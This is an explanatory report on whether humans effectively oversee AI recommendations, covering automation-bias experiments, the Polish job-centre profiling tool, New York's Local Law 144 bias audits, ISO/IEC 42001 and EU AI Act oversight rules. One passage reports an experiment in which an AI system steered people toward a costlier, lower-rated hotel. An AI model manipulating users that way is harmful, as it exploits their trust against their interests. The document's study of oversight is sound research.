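In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that appeared to come from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

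The effect looks much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which asked medical experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with AI support. In 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, the experts moved across a 25 percent threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, or 38 in 560.

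That 7 percent cannot be compared with the radiologists' figures because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert was already wrong. The share of wrong advice that experts accepted could therefore be much higher. Still, when the advice crossed the threshold and the experts followed it, they lost slightly more correct judgements than they gained.

Recent experiments suggest that people tend to follow advice from language models even when it is wrong. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave about 1,300 people reasoning puzzles and access to a chatbot set up to give some wrong answers. ČT24's *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady* reports that participants consulted the chatbot about half the time when it was available. They followed its advice in 93 percent of cases when it was right and in more than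 70 percent when it was wrong. The modest gap between the two figures shows that participants did little to separate good answers from bad ones.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined a different choice, whether to answer at all. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants difficult questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The AI's advice was deliberately wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* gives the main figures. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent. Across conditions, the share of correct answers was 27.5 percent without AI and 9.2 percent with it, while confidence was nearly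 twice as high with AI.

Film trivia is very different from a benefits claim, and the participants had little chance of checking the answers. The result still matters because many reviewers can do something other than approve or refuse. The caseworker, for example, can hold a file and ask the applicant for another document. If a confident recommendation makes her feel that she already knows enough, she may stop doing this, and the office would see only that files were moving faster.

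Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in. All four studies without the bias used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias could come from participants who had no incentive to review carefully. This is a good reason not to apply laboratory percentages to a benefits office, but the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and wrong advice still affected them badly.

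People who resist wrong advice do not necessarily make better use of correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of automation bias, which the study coded as following incorrect advice, was 3.9 percent among cadets and 9.0 percent among the public. But the cadets' training and experience did not appear to make them more willing to follow correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the comparison can't show what caused their lower rate of automation bias.

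### The Harvard study of 228 evaluators

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most closely resembles the work of an office that screens applications. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, during a real competition, its 2024 health challenge. They took 48 submissions and asked 228 people to pass or fail each one they saw. Of the 228 people, 72 were experts (MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates) and 156 were students or recent graduates.

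GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, assessed each submission against five criteria. Three were objective, such as whether the project had at least a prototype. The other two were matters of judgement, including whether the submission was good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time. Each participant worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with only a recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. All participants could read the full submission, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

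Participants who were not shown the model's recommendation matched it 54 percent of the time. This rose to 73 percent when they saw the recommendation alone and 75 percent when they also saw the rationale. Most of the increase came from submissions the model recommended failing, where decisions matched the recommendation 38 percent of the time when participants didn't see it, about 60 percent when they saw it alone, and 65 percent when they also saw the rationale. When the model recommended a pass, the match rate rose only from 78 to 88 percent, and the rationale made no difference.

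The rationale influenced participants most on the criteria that required judgement, where they were least able to check it. On those criteria, they followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than recommendations without one. On the objective criteria, there was no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded alike. Lane and colleagues stress that the rationale did not show how the model had reached its verdict. GPT-4 generated both the verdict and the rationale as plausible text, so a convincing rationale was not independent evidence for the verdict.

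*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) also examined the quality of the decisions, since complying with the AI's recommendations would not have been a problem if they had been right. Across 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI outperformed people working alone. Adding the AI's rationale increased compliance but did not improve quality further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a 2026 version in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Participants with explanations also rejected substantially more submissions that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

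Even when they saw the model's rationale, these reviewers passed about 35 percent of the submissions that the model recommended failing. Some of these decisions were what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. According to Wright, the explanations reduced productive overrides because participants relied on the persuasive text and checked less themselves. Reviewers can therefore override a model often and still do poorly at catching its errors.

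In the mouse-tracking data, participants who clicked more while considering an objective rejection were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. The extra clicking may have been part of a careful review that led them to the error, or they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

### Overrides and fairness

The EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers stop AI systems from discriminating, as lawmakers often hope they will. The study involved 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. One AI system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were stated or implicit.

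Reviewers may override AI systems more often when they suspect discrimination, but suspicion doesn't reliably indicate an error. In an older experiment, participants decided whether to override an AI system that predicted from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when the explanation highlighted words related to gender. These overrides were no more accurate than those made after seeing words relevant to the job.

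*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that financial incentives can lead people to avoid explanations of an AI's predictions. Participants used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Whether the AI's advice was right depends on whether the standard is profit or equal treatment, and the bonus rewarded only profit.

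### The Polish profiling tool

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised tool to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Frontline staff entered demographic information and the answers to an interview, and the software gave each entry a score. The interview questions sounded open-ended but had predetermined answers. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. The total score determined the profile, and the profile determined what help the person could apply for. The tool put 2 percent of unemployed people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

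Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling people into groups shut many of them out of active labour-market programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. The adviser was therefore an important safeguard, and she formally had the authority to change the profile.

Advisers were reluctant to use that authority. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, found that they held back even though they were critical of the algorithm. Automation bias in the usual sense can't fully explain this, since people who distrust a tool are not deferring to its supposed expertise. The study attributes the reluctance to policy and the organisation of work, including ambiguous rules, electronic surveillance, local management and working conditions.

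According to the EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads and too little training, and they lacked clear guidelines on when and how to override the software. The way the software presented its results made it hard to judge whether they suited the person concerned. In some offices, managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Advisers in those offices had lost part of their right to decide, although the national rules still gave it to them.

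Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe advisers using their discretion to work around the tool without openly correcting it. For instance, an adviser could influence a score through the way she recorded an answer, and the file would then show a computer-generated profile that nobody had changed. Recorded overrides would therefore understate her influence. But hidden influence is a poor substitute for the right to decide, because neither the unemployed person nor an auditor can see or challenge it.

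Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, faced similar pressure from above. They were formally responsible for reviewing the automated debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under policies and targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

### What improves review

*Deciding before seeing the output* prevents a score from anchoring the reviewer's first judgement, but she may still abandon that judgement once she sees the output. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own initial estimates and still gave up 38 correct judgements to follow wrong advice. If an organisation stores both the first judgement and the final decision, it can see when the system changed someone's mind and whether the change was for the better.

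*Training* has less evidence behind it than its prominence in the law suggests. The Harvard participants received a 12-minute introduction and practised on three sample submissions, but without AI, so they got no experience of catching its mistakes. Knowledge of the field did not protect the experts among them from those mistakes either. A course on this system's known errors, with examples to find, would probably help the benefits office more than another course on benefits law.

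*More time* helps mainly when reviewers would otherwise be rushed. In the Wharton experiment, a short deadline made participants rely more on the chatbot. Among the pathology experts, time pressure left the frequency of automation bias at about 7 percent but made the resulting errors larger. Neither finding shows that doubling the time would improve review when reviewers already have plenty. Extra time will also do little for a caseworker who lacks the documents needed to check the AI's output, such as a payslip.

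The evidence on *explanations* is the most contradictory. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Incorrect recommendations with limited, easily understood explanations significantly reduced their accuracy. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch, in which people caught 16.2 percent of a language model's errors when it explained its answers and 37.5 percent when it gave only a confidence score. The first version of their paper presented explanations as a trap. The August 2026 revision reports no statistically significant difference between the four kinds of support (p = .055) and concludes that no single kind works everywhere.

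The reader's expertise matters too. A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 asked primary care physicians and lay people to diagnose skin lesions with various kinds of AI support. DHInsights (2026) reports that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations, and MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* emphasizes the user's expertise. According to its title, the parole experiment found that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer. Together, these studies suggest that an explanation helps when it points the reviewer to something she can verify. For example, she can check "Income of €1,400 on the March payslip" against the payslip, but "the applicant's circumstances appear inconsistent" gives her a reason to stop looking without giving her a specific fact to check.

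Warnings may work better than general advice to be careful. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI system steered people towards a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative. Half of the control group chose that hotel, compared with 13 percent of people who were warned during the conversation. Results for a group that received a warning and a forced pause for reflection did not differ significantly from those for the control group or the warning-only group, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pause helps. Warnings also require a way to detect bad advice as it arrives, which a benefits office may not have.

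The effect of *accountability* depends on what people are accountable for. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants for correct answers and penalised wrong ones. Participants then sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Reviewers also responded to Chan's bonuses and Robodebt's targets, which rewarded something other than a correct and fair decision. If the benefits office counts only cleared files, or investigates only overrides, it encourages its caseworker to agree with the AI.

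### Working conditions that predict control

The difficulty or risk of disagreeing with the AI is the condition with the most consistent support, appearing in both the 2,784-person experiment and the Polish job centres. An auditor can count the clicks needed to accept and to reject a recommendation, read the productivity targets, and ask what happened to the last few people who overrode the system. Staff interviews are essential because managers may forbid overrides without putting the ban in writing. Scepticism among staff is not much reassurance that they control the decisions, since the Polish advisers were very sceptical too.

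The reviewer also needs access to evidence she can use to check the output. The auditor should find out whether the caseworker can open the original payslip, whether she opens it before deciding, and whether her workload leaves her time to read it.

Reviewers' expertise and incentives matter, but auditors can easily overrate them. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners but still accepted many of them, so qualifications are weak evidence of how many errors a reviewer will catch. Rewarding accuracy helps only if the office learns which decisions were wrong, through appeals, rechecks or known test cases. Without that information, it can reward speed or agreement with the AI, but not accuracy.

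## What do algorithmic audits examine today?

Few audits collect this kind of evidence about reviewers. New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion, requires some of the best-documented audits. Auditors compare how often a tool favours men and women, and members of different racial groups. The comparison can expose discrimination, but it can't show whether recruiters think about the tool's scores or simply follow them.

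### Whom Local Law 144 covers

The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a job counts if the employee works at least part of the time in a New York office, or works remotely but is associated with one. The law covers screening at any stage, including tools that only pick candidates for interview. It does not cover a tool that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet.

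The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. Under the final rules, reproduced in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), this means the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's decision.

If an employer ranks candidates by a weighted total of an AI score (40 percent), a work test (30 percent) and an interview (30 percent), the law applies. If the employer cuts the AI score to 30 percent and raises the other two to 35, the law probably doesn't apply, although the score still makes up nearly a third of the total. The first draft of the rules also covered outputs used to "overrule or modify" human conclusions, but the final version dropped "or modify". So a tool isn't covered merely because its score shifts a recruiter's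 estimate without reversing it, as in the anchoring experiments.

Employers apply this test of human control to themselves. A recruiter may describe the score as one factor among five and still follow it in nearly every case. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI audits hiring tools, said many employers consider themselves outside the law because their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". That argument is insufficient under the rules, because a recruiter can make the final decision on every candidate and still give the tool's score more weight than anything else she considers. Employers have an incentive to overstate human control, as they do under California's rules.

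### How the bias audit works

Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary of the audit on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if one exists, but the rules do not require the employer to offer one.

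For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people who move forward divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In New York City's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48.0 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0 percent) move forward, so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. The combinations show a gap that the comparison between men and women does not, since 42.0 percent of Black men move forward compared with 52.2 percent of white men, which gives Black men a ratio of 0.806.

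Readers often compare impact ratios with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to audit results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

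The ratio is also unstable for small groups. In the city's example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, for a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.902. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as this one does, but must justify the exclusion and still report the group's numbers.

For tools that score candidates without selecting them, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the two scoring rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the women's selection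 rate is a third of the men's.

### The same ratio with or without human judgement

Two employers use the same screening tool, and each receives applications from 500 men and 500 women. For each employer, the tool recommends interviewing 250 men and 200 women. At the first employer, a recruiter accepts every recommendation. The selection rates are 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

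At the second employer, a recruiter reads every application. She turns down 30 men and 30 women whom the tool recommended, and interviews 30 other men and 30 other women instead. This changes the outcome for 120 people, but she still interviews 250 men and 200 women, so the ratio is still 0.8.

With a scoring tool, the recruiter cannot affect the ratio, because the auditor calculates it from the scores. The published figure would be the same whether the recruiter followed every score or ignored them all.

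The law does not require it, but an auditor could learn a little more by calculating the ratio twice, once from the tool's recommendations and once from the list of people who reached an interview. If the ratios differed, something must have changed the selection between the two stages. If they were equal, the recruiter could still have made changes, as the second employer's case shows, and the auditor could not tell from either ratio whether her changes were right.

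### What employers have posted

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large search for these audits, in which researchers and student investigators checked employers' websites. According to Gerchick and colleagues, they found only 13 unique audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* lists some innocent explanations: the company may not use automated tools, may use them in a way that does not "substantially assist" it, or may have posted the audit somewhere obscure. The student investigators found some audits in website footers and drop-down menus.

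Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, that employers and vendors had posted by early November 2024. These included audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though this software does not always score or rank people. Despite the annual requirement, the researchers could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 to a follow-up from 2024.

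In the 2024 study, 96 percent of impact ratios exceeded 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. These findings can both be true because each audit contains many ratios. The 2024 study collected 386 ratios from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so a 4 percent failure rate would average roughly one failure per report.

Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. The law requires auditors to count these people but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could matter. If S of N known applicants from a group were selected, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

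S ÷ (N + x) and (S + x) ÷ (N + x)

The lower limit is the impact ratio if every unknown applicant belonged to the group and was rejected, and the upper limit is the ratio if they all belonged to it and were selected. In the city's own example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, and 250 applicants were unknown. If the top group's rate stays fixed, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70 percent of ratios could have been below 0.8 under the lower-limit assumption, which the researchers accept is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was still 28 percent.

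Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16 percent of the audit reports used it. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. The ratios in such an audit depend on the random numbers, so they would be much the same for a fair tool and a discriminatory one.

### What auditors test, what they can see and who hires them

Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Nearly every audit covered only the categories that the law requires, so disability, age and pregnancy were missing. In 62 percent of audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool had been used for. The audits usually did not state how much access the auditor had to the system. The researchers cite earlier interviews suggesting that many auditors had serious difficulty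 getting the data they thought they needed.

Under the rules, an auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, are employed by the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. But the city does not appoint or approve auditors, and DCWP says that a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product. Fichter's firm had completed audits for a few dozen vendors, according to NYSSCPA. This fits the wider pattern in algorithmic auditing, where the audited organisation usually pays.

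Commissioning one audit for all of a vendor's customers can be efficient, but the result may reveal little about any one of them. An employer may rely on pooled data from other companies if it contributed some of its own or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted reports with identical results, and could not tell how much data each had contributed. A recruiter at one company might follow the tool closely while her counterpart at another hardly looks at it. Pooling their records would hide that difference, even from an auditor who was looking for it.

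### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an assessment of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city agency had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and identified one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential instances in the same set.

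Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, data and methods, and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts Local Law 144 audits, so it has an interest in how strictly the city reads the rules. The figure of 17 counts issues, not companies, so it does not show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample came from lists of employers whose audits researchers had already found, which excluded employers that posted nothing, so the true rate of non-compliance could be much higher or lower.

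The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but people had trouble filing them through 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls were misrouted and never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if every call reached the agency, some violations could go unreported because a rejected candidate may not know that a tool scored her. Fines run up to $1,500 a day after the first violation, so a year of unaudited use could cost an employer more than $500,000, but only if the violation is detected.

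The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to improve how it handles complaints, monitor the annual deadlines, consult the city's technology office and use more interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The interviews and demonstrations could be the most useful change for human control, because an investigator who watches a recruiter work can see whether the score is only one factor among several.

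The agency has since gained staff and a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Levine announced a research and analytics division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That autumn the agency also issued a policy statement warning against harmful uses of algorithms, and in October it proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. These changes allow it to enforce Local Law 144 more actively, but its biggest recent success, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

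Connecticut's rules on employment tools, which take effect in October 2027, draw on the New York law but omit its mandatory audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the state focuses on notices to applicants and employees. Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers there will have a reason to commission audits voluntarily.

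### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification attests

A bias audit examines a tool's results, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, applies to an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it develops or uses AI. The organisation has to set objectives, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its performance, audit itself and correct problems. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls the standard lists. Independent certification bodies, rather than ISO, issue certificates after examining documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between.

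If the benefits office from the earlier sections obtained a certificate, the public would know that it had a system for managing AI and that an outside auditor had found evidence of staff following it. But the standard sets no minimum review time per file and no minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch, so the certificate's value as evidence of human control depends heavily on the goals the office chose. If the office's procedure requires a caseworker to review every recommendation, an auditor might be satisfied with her training record and a sample of signed files. If the office aimed to catch 80 percent of wrong recommendations, the auditor would expect to see measurements and some response when the rate fell to 40 percent.

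Certification also does not establish that a particular model is accurate or that its use is lawful. Buyers should check whose management system the certificate covers. The company that sold the benefits office its software may hold a certificate for its own development work, but that certificate does not show how many files the caseworker has to clear each day.

### Audit-washing and the case for narrow audits

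Critics use the term "audit-washing" for using an audit to gain trust that its findings don't justify. Gerchick and colleagues give several examples from New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version didn't report the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based only on test data showed every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

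News coverage made the problem worse. The law requires companies only to calculate and publish certain ratios, but when it took effect, some outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. An applicant who read that coverage and then found an audit on an employer's website could easily conclude that the city had approved the tool.

The argument for narrow audits is that outsiders can check a specific calculation but not a vague assurance, such as a broader review's finding of "responsible use of AI." Employers published ratios below 0.8 in more than half of the audits, which they would have had little reason to do voluntarily. Because employers had to report unknown applicants, Gerchick and colleagues could show how uncertain the ratios were. The Comptroller's auditors could identify 17 potential violations because the rules specify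 what an audit must contain.

Both arguments are sound and compatible. An impact ratio from an employer's own recent data is useful for comparing outcomes between groups, but it is misleading when somebody presents it as an assessment of the whole hiring process. Gerchick and colleagues point out that this process often includes human decision-makers and several connected tools. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.98 while its recruiters reject every candidate below the tool's cut-off without opening the application.

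### Questions about human control that these audits leave open

An auditor could meet the requirements of Local Law 144 in full without answering any of the following questions, and ISO/IEC 42001 fixes no minimum result for them:

- How much weight do recruiters give the score in practice, whatever the policy prescribes?
- Do they read the application before they see the score, and for how long?
- When the tool wrongly ranks a good candidate low, how often does a recruiter notice?
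- When recruiters depart from the ranking, are they usually right?
- What happens to a recruiter who departs from it often?
- If she advances a candidate whom the tool rejected, does that person actually get the interview?

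## What does conformity assessment under the EU AI Act check about human oversight?

The EU AI Act goes further than the New York law because it bans the sale of a high-risk system unless people can oversee it effectively. The provider must show this through a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself if the system scores job or loan applicants. The assessment takes place before the system goes on sale, when customers have not yet decided how many people will review the outputs or how long each review may take.

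A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or its use. Annex I of the Act lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. Annex III lists uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so providers of recruitment and credit tools do not have to complete the assessment yet.

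Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a recruitment tool to a supermarket chain (the deployer). *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools usually work. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a comparable form, scores how well each candidate matches the job, and ranks the candidates to produce a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision.

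### What Article 14 requires the provider to build

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

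- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The recruitment tool might warn that it tends to underrate people with career breaks, show which parts of a CV lowered a score, and let the recruiter move a rejected candidate onto the shortlist. Article 14 does not specify how many wrong rankings the recruiter should catch or how long she should have for each CV. Its only number is for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

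A provider may struggle to supply this information if its tool relies on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues, who developed their analysis with a bank's compliance and software teams, find that the provider may not get the technical details it needs to demonstrate compliance. The recruiter then gets less information too, because the provider cannot explain a score it does not understand.

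### How the provider assesses its own system

The provider must first decide whether its system is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people can over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them, and that the Act sets no standard for verifying the human's role in such cases. The software company could not use the exemption, because its system profiles people and the Act always treats Annex III systems that do so as high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning, register the system, and show the authorities its assessment if they ask.

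For uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, the European Commission's *Article 43*, an official online copy of the provision, prescribes a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act's requirements.
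2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the system is sold.

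The second step matters most for human oversight, because the documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. The rigor of that assessment depends on what the provider counts as evidence. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into specific checks. It distinguishes controls, such as procedures and documentation, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its checks on human agency and oversight are controls. One confirms that an operator can take over from the system at any time, and another that the logs would reveal tampering. Five of the seven checks on robustness and safety are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks.

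The list is a research proposal and is not presented as exhaustive, so a provider could do more. A provider that followed only the list would learn a good deal about how its software handles unusual data but nothing about whether recruiters notice a bad ranking.

### When an outside body is involved

Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in place of such standards. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority,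 the public body that enforces the Act, does this assessment instead.

AI in products covered by Annex I usually goes through the assessment that the product law already prescribes, which may or may not involve an outside body. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the EU's amended text, the manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

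The provider of a recruitment or credit tool may assess the tool itself even if it follows no harmonised standards, but it then gives up the legal presumption that the tool meets the requirements those standards cover.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If the standard on human oversight required little evidence about reviewers, a provider could comply with it, and an authority would then have to prove that the oversight was ineffective. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide this presumption. The Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality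 management system that the Act requires, and has requested a new standard.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing the standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The full text costs at least €105.20, and the table of contents is free.

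The contents list three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In a recruitment setting, these might correspond to checking a sample of past rejections, looking at a candidate whom the system has flagged as unusual, and watching the rankings as they appear. Other headings in the DIN contents cover:

- *Automation bias*, with separate clauses on awareness and on testing.
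- *Intervention functions*, with a clause each for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving the system to a safe state.
- *Measures that deployers implement*, with clauses on the conditions for them and their documentation, limitations on residual risk, and notifications.
- *Risk management*, with clauses on the time available to react, on overload and conflict, and on reviewing who is assigned to oversight.

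These headings cover several of the working conditions that affected reviewers in the experiments and in the Polish job centres, but they do not show how demanding the clauses are. "Testing for automation bias" could mean a trial with 200 working recruiters or an afternoon with the provider's own staff.

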